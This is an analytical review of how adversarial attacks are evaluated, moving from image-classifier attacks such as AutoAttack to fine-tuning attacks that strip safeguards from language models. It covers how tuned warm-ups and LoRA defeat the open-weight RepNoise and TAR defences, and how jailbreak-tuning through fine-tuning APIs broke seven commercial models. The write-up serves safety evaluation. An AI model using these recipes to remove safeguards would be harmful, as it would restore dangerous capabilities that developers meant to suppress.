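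One study compared Auto-PGD with six versions of ordinary PGD on 43 models. The six versions used three step sizes, each with and without momentum, which carries part of the previous step into the next. When all of them used cross-entropy, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models, although picking the best of six for each model is itself a small sweep. The strongest fixed version, with momentum and a step size of ε/4, left the models with 54.8% accuracy on average, and Auto-PGD left them with a slightly lower 54.0%. Auto-PGD lost mainly on defences that hide their gradients, where the extreme step size of 2ε often worked best.

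AutoAttack combines two versions of Auto-PGD, which use different loss functions, with two older attacks. FAB searches for the smallest successful change, and Square Attack tries random coloured squares without using gradients. AutoAttack succeeds on an image if any of the four attacks changes its label. On 48 of 49 models, AutoAttack found lower accuracy than the original papers had reported, using the same settings for every model. The difference was more than 10 points on 13 models and more than 30 on eight. On the remaining model, its result was within 0.03 points of the accuracy found by an attack that had used 180 restarts.

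AutoAttack is untuned, but it adjusts its step size to the model and the image during each run, which replaces much of a sweep. A fixed configuration can therefore be strong if it lets the most sensitive setting vary. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack only as a minimal test for new defences.

### An automated search against the defaults

Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) made the most direct comparison of library defaults with tuned attacks in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*. They ran four older attacks (PGD, C&W, DeepFool and FGSM, which takes a single gradient step) on nine defended CIFAR-10 models, with ε at 4/255 and the default settings from two popular attack libraries. They recorded the best of the four results for each model.

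Their program then searched for a better configuration for each model. It could choose among the same four attacks and change their settings, including the step size, the number of steps and the number of repetitions, but not their loss functions. It did not change the models, except that it could substitute a smooth function for any component without a usable gradient when calculating the attack's direction. The gain therefore comes almost entirely from the settings.

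The table gives accuracy under attack in per cent. The last column comes from a separate experiment in the same paper, in which AutoAttack ran with its standard settings.

| Defence | Best default | After search | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 47.1 | 47.0 | 44.8 |
| Thermometer encoding (recodes the pixels) | 13.4 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| JPEG compression and distorted output scores | 35.9 | 30.3 | 0.6 |
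| Detector of altered images | 6.6 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Input transformations | 14.5 | 8.4 | 22.3 |
| Ensemble of diverse models | 35.0 | 17.3 | 4.1 |
| Distillation | 6.9 | 6.6 | 2.9 |
| k-Winners (makes the loss jagged) | 25.4 | 14.7 | 19.8 |
| k-Winners with adversarial training | 64.7 | 62.4 | 64.9 |

The search lowered accuracy by 5.5 points on average. The largest drop in Yao and colleagues' table is 17.7 points, from 35.0% to 17.3% on the diverse ensemble, though their text gives it as 17.3 points. After the search, PGD was the best attack on seven of the nine models. The tuned versions typically moved by ε/10 per step instead of ε/40, and took more than 60 steps instead of 40. The default was weak because 40 steps of ε/40 can move a pixel by only ε in total, which is half the width of the permitted range.

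The gains from tuning varied widely around the average. The tuning gap was 0.1 points on the adversarially trained model, so an evaluator who tested only models of that kind would have concluded that the defaults were fine. The diverse ensemble and the JPEG defence looked about equally robust under the defaults, at 35.0% and 35.9%, but were 13 points apart after the search.

Untuned AutoAttack did better than the tuned older attacks on six of the nine models. Replacing an old attack with a good standard one usually helped more than tuning the old one. The exceptions were the input-transformation model and the two k-Winners models.

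### Image testing in 2025 and 2026

AutoAttack is still the standard attack for testing image classifiers. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) says that RobustBench, the main public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, currently uses it. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to its fixed hyperparameters, automatic convergence checks, and variety of attacks.

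Some researchers weaken the default attack to save computing time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ran 40 steps instead of the default 100, left out FAB and used a quarter of the test images. For the models tested, the resulting accuracies were only about 0.5% higher than those on the leaderboard.

Faulty software can weaken an attack far more than default settings do. *AttackBench* (2024) tested more than 100 implementations of gradient attacks in over 800 configurations, and *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) summarises the results. The benchmark scores each attack by how close it gets to the best result of all the attacks combined. On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another. An evaluator who used the second library's version without checking it would have run a very weak attack, even though Auto-PGD is well respected.

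In 2023, Floris, Mura and colleagues returned to tuning for each model in *Improving Fast Minimum-Norm Attacks with Hyperparameter Optimization*. The attack they tuned searches for the smallest successful change to each image, so one run shows how accuracy falls as ε grows, whereas AutoAttack needs a separate run for every ε. For each of nine robust models, they tried 16 combinations of loss function, optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into steps) and step-size schedule, and tuned the numerical settings of each combination on 100 images.

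The best combination left the models with an average accuracy of 64%, the same as AutoAttack. The worst left them with 96%, and every combination that used cross-entropy left at least 83%. The step sizes had already been tuned in these weaker attacks, so a sweep over step sizes alone would have made all nine models look far more robust than they were. On 1,000 separate images, the two configurations that Floris and colleagues selected gave results comparable to AutoAttack's. The study therefore shows that tuning can make a different kind of attack match AutoAttack, but it doesn't show that the tuned attack is stronger.

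In 2026, Scionis and colleagues ran a pool of minimum-norm attacks almost entirely at default settings, and used 17 models to decide how many queries each attack should get. The same configuration carried over well to 13 other models, where the average score for closeness to the best known attack differed by less than 0.4 percentage points from that of the first group. Their results also showed that six years of work since AutoAttack had found very little that it misses on models of this kind. At the usual ε and with the largest budget, their suite lowered accuracy by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack when the limit applied to the total size of the change, but AutoAttack was 0.2 points ahead when the limit applied to each pixel.

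Settings tuned on one classifier do not always work as well on others. Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, tuned a new query-based attack on one CIFAR-10 classifier and reused nearly all the settings on two ImageNet models. On the CIFAR-10 classifier, the attack needed an average of 107 queries, compared with 147 for Square Attack at its suggested settings. On the ImageNet models, it needed more queries on average than Square Attack (239 against 221 and 311 against 204), although its median was lower on one of them. The models also differ in other ways, so the settings may not fully explain the results.

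### Defences that a standard attack misses

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), published in the same year as AutoAttack, makes the strongest case against relying on any standard suite. Tramèr and colleagues selected thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences and broke them all, although the developers of almost all of them had already tried adaptive attacks. The techniques they used were already well known, but no single strategy would have worked on every defence. They concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and always need tuning to the particular defence.

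Their attack on k-Winners shows how much this kind of tuning can involve. In each layer of the network, k-Winners keeps only the largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which outputs it keeps, so the loss changes abruptly and the gradient at one point is almost useless for predicting the loss a short distance away. The developers had used attacks of 20 to 40 steps and reported 50.0% accuracy for an adversarially trained version at an ε of 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues first increased PGD to 400 steps, but the loss fluctuated wildly and the attack seemed to succeed only by chance. They then smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image at every step. A hundred of these steps reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

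Default attacks can also fail because a detector catches the images they produce. *The Odds are Odd*, another of the thirteen, compares the model's scores for an image with its scores for noisy copies, and rejects the image if they differ too much. It catches PGD images, which tend to make the model abnormally confident, and C&W images, which are so close to the decision boundary that noise changes their label. Running PGD for more steps would only raise the confidence further. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each image until the model's scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. This reduced the detection rate from the developers' claimed 71.4% to 17%, and then to zero once the attack also took the noise into account.

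Yao and colleagues put the claim about automation to the test. They collected components from existing hand-made attacks, including loss functions and ways of removing a defensive layer, and had their program search for combinations that worked on 24 defences. It found attacks 3.0 to 50.8 points stronger than AutoAttack on ten of them and about as strong on the rest. These are some of the results, again as accuracy under attack in per cent:

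| Defence | AutoAttack | Full search |
|---|---|---|
| Five adversarially trained models from RobustBench | 57.1 to 62.8 | 57.2 to 62.8 |
| Adversarial training with a detector | 77.6 | 26.9 |
| k-Winners with adversarial training (ε = 4/255) | 64.9 | 17.7 |
| Input transformations (ε = 4/255) | 22.3 | 12.1 |
| Random rotation added to a RobustBench model | 49.5 | 42.0 |

On the model with a detector, the search also beat the best attack that the model's developers had built by hand, which left 31.6% accuracy. On another detector, the search left 3.1% accuracy, while Tramèr and colleagues had reduced it to zero. The claim that such attacks "cannot be automated" was therefore too strong even in 2021, and AI agents now automate some of the design work. But people had invented the components that the program combined, and Yao and colleagues expected new kinds of attack to still need experts.

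Against the k-Winners defense, adding a different kind of attack lowered accuracy far more than tuning the existing ones. Searching over the settings of the four older attacks lowered accuracy from 64.7% to 62.4%. Adding an attack that estimates the gradient from the model's outputs, with 30 seconds for each image, lowered it to 17.7%.

A good standard attack works well against defences that change only what the model has learned, mainly adversarial training. Their gradients are informative, and neither per-model tuning nor a much wider search finds many more errors. The same attack is unreliable against defences that add something to the computation, such as a component without a usable gradient, random changes to the input or a rule for rejecting images. Yao and colleagues had to extend AutoAttack to cope with components that have no gradient, because its gradient attacks would otherwise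 have failed on them. The limitation remains in 2026, and Scionis and colleagues warn that their own suite does not faithfully evaluate defences that hide their gradients.

Disagreement between the attacks in a suite is a warning sign. In Croce and Hein's tests, the three gradient attacks left a standard adversarially trained model with 44.8%, 44.3% and 44.8% accuracy. On another defence, one version of Auto-PGD left 89.5% accuracy and the other left 0%. Agreement is weaker evidence, because all the attacks may fail for the same reason. For example, none of AutoAttack's four components takes a detector into account, so they can all produce images that the detector rejects.

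## Two open-weight safeguards that failed when training settings changed

Developers of an open-weight model can't recall it, monitor its use or filter its answers once people have downloaded it. Any safeguard therefore has to be part of the weights and survive whatever further training an attacker tries. In 2024, two research groups published safeguards designed for this, RepNoise and TAR, and each group tested its own against several attack configurations. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2025; first released in December 2024) repeated those tests with small changes, and both safeguards largely failed.

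### RepNoise

Each layer of a language model turns the text it reads into a long list of numbers, called a representation. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, start from evidence that ordinary safety training leaves a model's representations of harmful text intact and only routes around them, which is why a little fine-tuning brings the harmful behaviour back. RepNoise tries to destroy those representations. It retrains the model to minimise

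ℓ_stability + α · ℓ_noise − β · ℓ_ascent.

Here ℓ_stability is the model's error on harmless text, ℓ_noise measures how far its representations of harmful text are from random noise, and ℓ_ascent is its error on harmful answers. Because ℓ_ascent is subtracted, training increases it. The constants α and β set the balance among the three terms.

Rosati and colleagues applied this to Llama-2-7B-Chat and then attacked the model by fine-tuning it on BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful questions and answers. Their main test used six configurations. A classifier scored the model's answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful), and both models scored 0.05 before the attack.

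| Learning rate | Training examples | Undefended model | RepNoise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00003 | 1,000 | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| 0.00003 | 10,000 | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| 0.00006 | 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| 0.00006 | 10,000 | 0.72 | 0.13 |
| 0.00008 | 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.11 |
| 0.00008 | 10,000 | 0.73 | 0.12 |

These results look very strong, but they cover a narrow range of learning rates, with the highest less than three times the lowest. Rosati and colleagues warned that a thorough hyperparameter search, higher learning rates, more data or a different set of harmful questions could still defeat RepNoise.

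### TAR

TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) includes the expected attack in training. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) used it mainly to keep Llama-3-8B-Instruct from revealing knowledge useful for building weapons. They measured biological knowledge with WMDP-Bio, 1,273 multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Random guessing scores 25%, and the undefended model scores 70.5%.

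TAR first scrambles the model's representations of the restricted material, much as RepNoise does. That alone brings accuracy down to 27.3%, but fine-tuning attacks then raise it to 61.6% on average. The second stage therefore simulates attacks. In each of 750 rounds, TAR fine-tunes the model for up to 64 steps as an attacker would and measures how uncertain the attacked model is about the next token. It then goes back to the weights from before the attack and adjusts them so that a similar attack would leave the model more uncertain. The full objective is to minimise

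λ_TR · E[ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ),

where θ stands for the model's weights and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack. L_TR falls as the attacked model becomes more uncertain, and L_retain rises if the model gets worse at ordinary text. The two λ constants set the balance between protection and usefulness.

E is an average over the attack configurations used in training. The six for biology combined three choices of data with two learning rates, 0.00002 and 0.00004. All six used the AdamW optimiser and a batch size of 64, updated every parameter, and started at the full learning rate.

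The first version of the TAR paper tested 28 configurations and claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. Qi and colleagues found that 20 of these used the same biology dataset and varied the learning rate, optimiser, schedule, batch size and fine-tuning method. The other eight used three other datasets. This sweep was larger than most, but no configuration combined a slow start with a gradual decay of the learning rate, and a software fault kept the order of the training data from varying properly. The sweep also left out tampering other than fine-tuning, such as deleting parts of the network, though TAR never claimed to resist that. Qi and colleagues used only fine-tuning as well.

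### Corrections to the tests

Fine-tuning normally goes through the examples in random order, so two runs with identical settings produce different models. The RepNoise code had shuffling turned off. Qi and colleagues turned it on, kept everything else the same and ran each attack five times with different random seeds. At the two higher learning rates, where Rosati and colleagues had reported scores of 0.10 to 0.13, the most harmful of the five runs scored almost as high as the undefended model.

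They did the same with three 1,000-step attacks on TAR. Its developers had reported that two of these attacks failed completely, leaving accuracy near 25%, and that one raised it to about 45%. In the repeated tests, the best of five runs exceeded 60% for each attack. The published scores for both safeguards fell within the range of the new runs, so they were genuine, but each came from only one data order.

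Turning on shuffling corrects the evaluation. An attacker who keeps the best of five runs is doing a small search, even without changing any hyperparameters. This takes five training runs and no skill.

The code for the RepNoise attack also had an error. It trained the model to reproduce the questions and the filler tokens that make all examples the same length, when it should have trained only on the harmful answers. After Qi and colleagues switched to the standard Hugging Face trainer, which trains on the answers only, the RepNoise model became as harmful as the undefended one. They also began sampling the model's answers instead of always taking the most likely token, so the error may not account for the whole change. The standard trainer also made attacks on TAR succeed more reliably.

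Of the RepNoise test questions, 75.3% also appeared in the data used to train the defence and to attack it. Qi and colleagues built separate sets of 4,986 attack examples and 699 test questions, and again found no significant difference between the defended and undefended models.

The first released TAR model's accuracy on WMDP varied greatly with prompt format. Evaluators usually give the model a bare question and check which of the letters A to D it assigns the highest probability. Qi and colleagues tried adding Llama 3's chat template, a special token that marks the start of a text, or both. The table shows percentage accuracy on WMDP-Bio without a fine-tuning attack.

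| Model | Bare question | Start token | Chat template | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 71.1 | 73.2 | 56.5 | 50.2 |
| TAR, first release | 24.0 | 39.8 | 30.0 | 35.4 |
| TAR, second release | 28.1 | 24.3 | 25.1 | 25.1 |

With the chat template, the first TAR model often answered in sentences, which the usual scoring ignores. When people or GPT-4o scored the whole answer, accuracy was above 45%, so the model had kept much of the knowledge it appeared to have lost. No weights changed, so this result corrects the measurement, although an attacker could use the same format.

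Qi and colleagues also ran more tests and found damage that the original ones had missed. TAR's developers had tracked ordinary ability with MMLU, a general-knowledge test. When Qi and colleagues ran it, the second TAR model scored 55.0%, compared with 65.7% for the undefended model. The gap was larger on GSM8K's school mathematics (4.8% compared with 74.4%) and on the programming test HumanEval (21.1% compared with 54.7%). The TAR model often produced gibberish in response to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" It also complied more often with harmful requests in general, and its rate on one benchmark rose from 4.3% to 18.8%. These results don't make the attack stronger, but they mean that part of TAR's low WMDP score may come from the model's trouble with biology of any kind.

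### Tuning the attack

Qi and colleagues then adjusted the attack to TAR. They plotted the model's error during fine-tuning and saw it jump in the first few steps, because the gradients there were enormous. At a constant learning rate, such gradients produce huge updates that probably wreck the model before it can learn anything. In the first version of their paper, Qi and colleagues noted that this was to be expected, since TAR's objective rewards weights that leave the model confused after an attack.

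The standard remedy for an unstable start is a warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually from near zero to its full value. One of the original attacks on TAR used a 30-step warm-up followed by a constant rate. Qi and colleagues lengthened the warm-up to 100 steps and let the rate decay gradually afterwards, but kept the same peak rate, data, batch size and total number of steps. The error then fell smoothly towards zero. The attack had sometimes failed with the original settings, but it now recovered most of the restricted knowledge in every run, using about the same amount of computation.

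This fully counts as per-target tuning, since they chose the settings after studying how this defence worked. It also took very little searching, because one look at the error curve pointed to the right warm-up. A blind sweep might have needed many trials to find it.

They used the same settings to fine-tune TAR on text that its developers, Tamirisa and colleagues, had selected as safe for the model to keep. The developers had tried that data at a constant learning rate for 500 steps, and accuracy had stayed at 24%. With the warm-up, the decay and 1,000 steps, most of the restricted knowledge came back. The text didn't contain that knowledge, so TAR must have hidden it without removing it.

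RepNoise had a similar weakness. Fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples restored much of the model's willingness to answer harmful questions, whether the examples gave the model a new, obedient persona or were ordinary questions and answers. Rosati and colleagues had tested RepNoise against both kinds of attack and found that it could mitigate them, so the outcome evidently depends on how the attacker runs them. Changing the training data goes further than changing hyperparameters, but the attacker controls both.

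### How a defence comes to fit its test

The revised paper by Tamirisa and colleagues has the best evidence of what went wrong because it reports a separate score for each of 26 attack configurations. Its table starts from one of the six configurations used to train TAR, extended from 64 steps to 500, and changes one setting at a time. Each score averages three runs.

| Change to the attack | Accuracy on WMDP-Bio (%) |
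|---|---|
| None | 25 |
| Learning rate doubled to 0.00004 | 25 |
| Harmful biology data that TAR had not seen | 24 |
| Batch size of 32 | 25 |
| Batch size of 128 | 26 |
| Warm-up of 30 steps | 25 |
| Different optimiser (Adadelta) | 43 |
| Learning rate that falls and restarts repeatedly | 53 |
| Learning rate cut to 0.000002 | 60 |
| LoRA | 68 |
| *Undefended model, no attack* | *70.5* |

LoRA is a common fine-tuning method that needs little compute. It trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original weights unchanged. Switching to LoRA raised accuracy by 43 points. The standard error of a single score on 1,273 questions is about 1.2 points, so sampling noise can't explain the increase.

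TAR held up well against attacks similar to those in its training, even when they ran almost eight times as long or used new data. Of the 26 configurations, 18 left accuracy between 24% and 30%. The other eight all used a different optimiser, a restarting schedule, a learning rate below the training range, or LoRA. TAR's protection extended beyond the six exact attack setups used in training, since some changes, including two other optimisers, didn't help the attacker. But it still depended on the training settings.

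A fixed test is more misleading for TAR than for an ordinary model, which wasn't trained to resist the attack's default settings. TAR's training searches for weights on which the training attacks fail, so testing with those attacks measures how well that search went. The objective doesn't directly limit how well the best attack outside the training set can do. Training can therefore lower the default score a lot while barely lowering the worst-case score, which widens the tuning gap.

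Changing the attack's training settings cut TAR's lead over RMU, an older knowledge-removal method that does not train against simulated attacks, from 40 points to 3. Under the unchanged configuration in the table, accuracy returned to 65% with RMU and stayed at 25% with TAR. Under the strongest of the 26 configurations for each method, accuracy reached 71% with RMU and 68% with TAR.

The faulty shuffling made the original tests even more similar to TAR's training. Tamirisa and colleagues traced it to a Hugging Face component that replaced their chosen seeds with a default one. As a result, every data order in those tests had also been used in TAR's training.

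TAR's developers fixed some weaknesses by adding the successful attack to the training. An early version failed against attacks that switched between restricted and permitted text partway through, which brought accuracy back to 58.7%. After the developers added a 64-step version of this attack to the training, two 500-step versions reached only 29.7%. The average over all 26 configurations fell from 44.9% to 35.2%, and the average for the other 24 fell from about 44% to 36%, so patching evidently helps against more than the attack it targets. LoRA attacks still reached 62% to 68%, and once a model is public, its developers can't patch the copies people already have.

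A sweep is also of limited use if the evaluator averages the results. The 28 configurations in the first version of the TAR paper included two that used LoRA, which largely broke the safeguard, according to TAR's developers. But the main table gave the mean of all 28, so those two made up only 7% of the average. An attacker who can try all 28 can use whichever works best. In the revised paper, the mean is 35.2% and the maximum is 68%, so a reader who sees only the mean could think that TAR had permanently removed most of the dangerous knowledge.

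### Revisions and narrower claims

Tamirisa and colleagues accepted several of the criticisms. They found that some of the restricted material had ended up in the data meant to preserve the model's ordinary abilities, and they blame this for the first model's sensitivity to prompt format. They cleaned the data and retrained, and Qi and colleagues confirmed that the second model no longer had that weakness. They also confirmed that results at 1,000 steps depended on the order of the data. The revised paper claims resistance to "hundreds of steps" of fine-tuning, down from 5,000 in the first version, and acknowledges that resistance to LoRA and to some learning rates varies.

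Some problems remain in the revision. The headline figure is still a mean, and none of the 26 configurations has a warm-up longer than 30 steps, although Qi and colleagues had shown that an attack with a longer one worked. They trained for 1,000 steps, so their result doesn't directly refute the new claim about 500 steps. The LoRA attack took only 500 steps, so its result does contradict any general version of that claim.

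Qi and colleagues recommend that developers either test a safeguard against the full range of attacks they claim it resists or narrow the claim to what they have tested. They compare this to the ratings for burglary-resistant safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can resist an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. It doesn't cover other tools or longer attempts. A comparable claim for TAR might be that it withstands 500 steps of full-parameter fine-tuning with AdamW, with a warm-up of at most 30 steps followed by a constant learning rate of 0.00002 or 0.00004. Qi and colleagues also want developers to use well-tested training software, repeat each attack with several seeds and report the worst result within the limits they choose.

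The comparison with safes also shows the limits of a narrow claim. A burglar has to work quickly and carry tools, but someone who has downloaded a model can take as long as they like and change the optimiser by editing a line of code. A safeguard that holds only for certain settings is therefore weak protection against a deliberate attacker. It may be more useful for ordinary users, who could otherwise remove a model's safeguards by accident while fine-tuning it for something harmless. Qi and colleagues count this kind of protection as real progress.

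## One fine-tuning recipe used against the models of several companies

Most commercial models have no safeguard like TAR, and one set of settings may be enough to break many of them. In July 2025, Murphy and colleagues used one set to break seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The weights are private, but customers could fine-tune the models by uploading training examples through an API.

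### What stayed the same and what changed

Jailbreak-tuning is harmful fine-tuning with extra text added to each harmful request in the training data. The attacker adds the same text when using the finished model. Some additions are jailbreaks, wording designed to stop a model from refusing, while others are meaningless trigger phrases or style instructions. Murphy and colleagues tested 15 additions in four groups. The strongest group, which they call "competing objectives", puts the model's training to be helpful in conflict with its training to refuse.

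The rest of the recipe was largely the same for every model. Each was trained for three epochs, or passes through the data, on 100 harmful examples from the same dataset mixed with 4,900 harmless ones, so 2% of the examples were harmful. However, Claude 3 Haiku had different harmless data from the other six models, and the paper gives no learning rate for any of the closed models. OpenAI's service takes a learning-rate multiplier instead of an actual rate, so even identical settings might not mean identical training.

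The choice of harmless data affects the result. In a separate test, Murphy and colleagues tried two harmless datasets on four models. GPT-4o mini generally became more harmful with one, and GPT-4o and two Gemini models with the other, so neither dataset was the strongest choice for every target. Claude's score is therefore not strictly comparable with the rest.

In February, *Illusory Safety*, a progress report by Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025), varied the mixture between companies. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku got 100 harmful examples, Gemini 1.5 Pro got 5,000, and a version of DeepSeek R1 got 1,500 along with 1,500 harmless ones. The July comparison gave every model the number of harmful examples that had already worked on GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, so the attack was not entirely untuned for those two.

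Trying 15 additions on each model is also a small search, over the training text rather than the hyperparameters. Murphy and colleagues allowed for the winner's curse when they ranked the attacks, and their main result concerns a group of additions, not the one that happened to score best on each model.

### Scores, lost ability and cost

Competing-objectives attacks consistently scored 0.8 or more on StrongREJECT, close to the maximum. In the February tests, no model had scored above 0.06 before fine-tuning. Results from plain harmful fine-tuning varied more. It brought GPT-4o to only about 0.35, and adding a style instruction to the same recipe raised that to 0.7 or more.

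With competing-objectives scores of at least 0.8, the safeguards clearly fail, provided the attacked models can still do useful work. To check whether they can, Murphy and colleagues gave the four OpenAI models 570 MMLU questions, ten from each subject. GPT-4.1 mini lost accuracy under every kind of fine-tuning, while the other three did about as well after jailbreak-tuning as before. A score near 80% on 570 questions has a margin of error of about three points either way, so the test would detect serious damage but could miss a small loss.

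The check did not include the Gemini models or Claude. For those, the main evidence that they kept their abilities is the StrongREJECT score, which does not test whether the answers are correct. One version of the February attack gave the DeepSeek model a score above 0.93, with only 1.7% refusals, but when Murphy and colleagues read the answers, they found that the model had stopped reasoning and that quality had dropped sharply. They instead reported a lower-scoring version whose answers they had inspected. An automatic sweep that kept the highest score would have selected the damaged model.

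A single fine-tuning run on a closed model cost about $50 on average and took between 1.5 and 4 hours. One on an open-weight model took about 15 minutes on H100 GPUs. Murphy and colleagues say that a single run on GPT-4.1 took ten minutes of an engineer's time and less than an hour in total.

### Why attacks differ most in the middle

Murphy and colleagues varied the hyperparameters on two open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They combined five learning rates, from 0.0001 to 0.002, with four proportions of harmful examples, from 0.2% (10 in 5,000) to 2%. They scored the model after each of five epochs, so 20 training runs per attack gave results for 100 configurations.

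Harmfulness tended to rise with the learning rate, the share of harmful data and the number of epochs. The attacks did about equally badly when all three were low and about equally well when all three were high. In between, the two competing-objectives attacks were clearly ahead of plain harmful fine-tuning and of an attack with a trigger phrase. Neither of those last two consistently beat the other, although trigger phrases had strengthened the attack on several closed models. *TamperBench* has since run its own sweeps on three kinds of jailbreak-tuning.

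The pattern at the extremes occurs because the score can't go below 0 or above 1. With very little training, no attack has changed the model enough to stop it refusing. With a lot of training, the model hardly refuses at all, so a stronger attack can't do much better.

The same limits distort comparisons between targets. Suppose that a model's score after an amount of training d is

S(d) = d² / (d² + k²),

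where k is the amount that brings the score to 0.5. Hypothetical model P has k = 1, and model Q has k = 4.

| Amount of training (d) | Model P | Model Q | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 40 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Q needs four times as much training as P to reach any given score, but an evaluator who uses one fixed configuration could report a huge difference or none, depending on the configuration. Real attacks are more complicated than this formula, since learning rate and number of examples are not interchangeable and too high a rate can wreck the model. Still, similar scores near the maximum are weak evidence that two models are equally easy to attack.

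Measuring how much training each target needs to reach a fixed score is more informative. Rosati and colleagues did this by counting steps to 60%. *TAMPERTEST* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) similarly monitors a model throughout fine-tuning instead of only before and after.

Some results on GPT-4 suggest that a single setting, the number of training epochs, can greatly change how much an attack appears to add. With 2% harmful data, one competing-objectives attack scored 0.51 more than plain harmful fine-tuning after three epochs, but only 0.24 more after four. A cipher attack scored 0.26 more after three epochs and no more after four, so an evaluator whose default was four epochs would have concluded that the cipher added nothing. Chance may explain part of the difference between three and four epochs, because the figures are noisy: the cipher attack was slightly behind plain fine-tuning with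 1% harmful data but ahead with 0.5% and 1.5%.

### What 2% harmful data missed

Google's service accepted training data that was entirely harmful, so an attacker could fine-tune Gemini on 100% harmful data instead of 2%. Murphy and colleagues tried both and found that the higher share raised scores by around 50 percentage points on Gemini 1.5 Flash and by around 10 to 20 on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The exact difference depended on the added text.

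This directly measures part of the tuning gap, and the result differs greatly between two models from the same company. The fixed recipe made 1.5 Flash look much harder to attack than 2.0 Flash, but using a larger share of harmful data narrowed the difference by 30 to 40 points. Murphy and colleagues think that 2.0 Flash was already close to the maximum, while 1.5 Flash learned the harmful behaviour more slowly and so benefited from more harmful data.

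The 50-point increase describes a typical attack on 1.5 Flash, not the best one. An attack that already scores 0.8 with 2% harmful data can gain at most 0.2, so the large increases must come from weaker attacks. An evaluator who tested only plain harmful fine-tuning at 2% could have badly underestimated the danger, but including the competing-objectives attacks would have made the underestimate much smaller. Choosing a strong attack partly replaced tuning, as using AutoAttack did for image classifiers.

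The comparison probably changed both the number of harmful examples and the number of harmless ones. A dataset of 5,000 examples contains 100 harmful ones at 2% and 5,000 at 100%, the same number that Gemini 1.5 Pro got in February. The gain could come from removing the harmless examples or from adding harmful ones, which matters to an evaluator deciding what to include in a sweep, though not to an attacker. Murphy and colleagues also didn't run their MMLU check on these models, so the models may have lost some ability as they became more harmful.

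### An attack that needed different settings

By contrast, Xie, Song and Luo (2025) report in *Attack via Overfitting* that their attack needs different hyperparameters depending on the model's size, the strength of its safety training and the length of the training examples. The attack fine-tunes a model in two rounds on ten harmless questions and answers, and they tested it on ten models.

One configuration was enough for all five open-weight models, which are similar in size (7 or 8 billion parameters). The GPT models needed other settings, and in the second round the larger GPT models trained with twice the learning-rate multiplier of the smaller ones. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 also got a different set of ten examples with shorter answers, because fine-tuning GPT-4o on the original examples took about six hours.

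After these adjustments, the attack succeeded on 92.6% to 97.5% of requests on every model, according to an AI judge following instructions that Xie and colleagues wrote. They also applied a much stricter rule to questions from six benchmarks, counting only answers that StrongREJECT's judge graded as fully specific and convincing. The success rate fell to between 37% and 40%, but the ten models were still close together, so scores bunching near the maximum don't fully explain their similar results.

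Xie and colleagues do not report how one configuration would have done on all ten models, so the effect of tuning the settings for each model is unknown. They also write that their settings "may not be the best choice". On closed models they could adjust only the batch size, the number of epochs and the learning rate. OpenAI's learning-rate multiplier has no exact equivalent on an open-weight model, so an evaluator could not use exactly the same configuration on both kinds of model.

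The two attacks probably respond differently to extra training. Jailbreak-tuning trains the model directly on the behaviour the attacker wants, so more training mostly helps until the score levels off, at least within the range Murphy and colleagues tested. In the overfitting attack, the model goes on refusing if it gets too little training and gives irrelevant answers or nonsense if it gets too much. If the workable range differs between models, a fixed configuration will fail on some of them, and the evaluator may mistake those failures for good safeguards.

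Xie and colleagues also found that an older attack depended on the order of its ten training examples, which few people would list among its settings. With the examples in their original order, the attack succeeded on 78% of requests to a Llama 2 model. Shuffling them, with everything else unchanged, reduced that to 8% in the worst case. Against RepNoise, however, shuffling made attacks more successful.

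### Whether the models share a weakness

All seven models in the July comparison are vulnerable to the same attack with the same settings. This is better evidence of a common weakness than seven separately tuned attacks would be. If the models' safeguards had failed for unrelated reasons, the attack would probably have done badly on at least one of them.

However, the weakness these models share may be very general. Fine-tuning is meant to make a model imitate the examples a customer supplies, and a model that learns from useful examples will usually learn from harmful ones too. If so, the recipe worked on all seven models because they are easy to train, and its success is weak evidence of how each company's safety training works.

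The models may have a more specific weakness to competing-objectives attacks, which were the strongest group on all or nearly all of them. The additions that worked best as prompts without fine-tuning also tended to produce the most harmful models when Murphy and colleagues trained on them. They caution that this correlation rests on few data points, especially among prompts that work well by themselves. If the correlation holds, developers could use prompt tests, which take less compute than fine-tuning, to find the fine-tuning attacks that most need attention.

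In February, Murphy and colleagues suggested that adding the same text to every example concentrates the training on one weak point. By July they still had no full explanation, and they could not explain why scores after jailbreak-tuning were so similar across models when scores after plain harmful fine-tuning were not. The upper limit of the scale probably accounts for some of this similarity. The recipe's success shows that the models share a vulnerability, but its cause may differ between them, so a defence that fixes one model might not fix the others.

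### The claim about newer models

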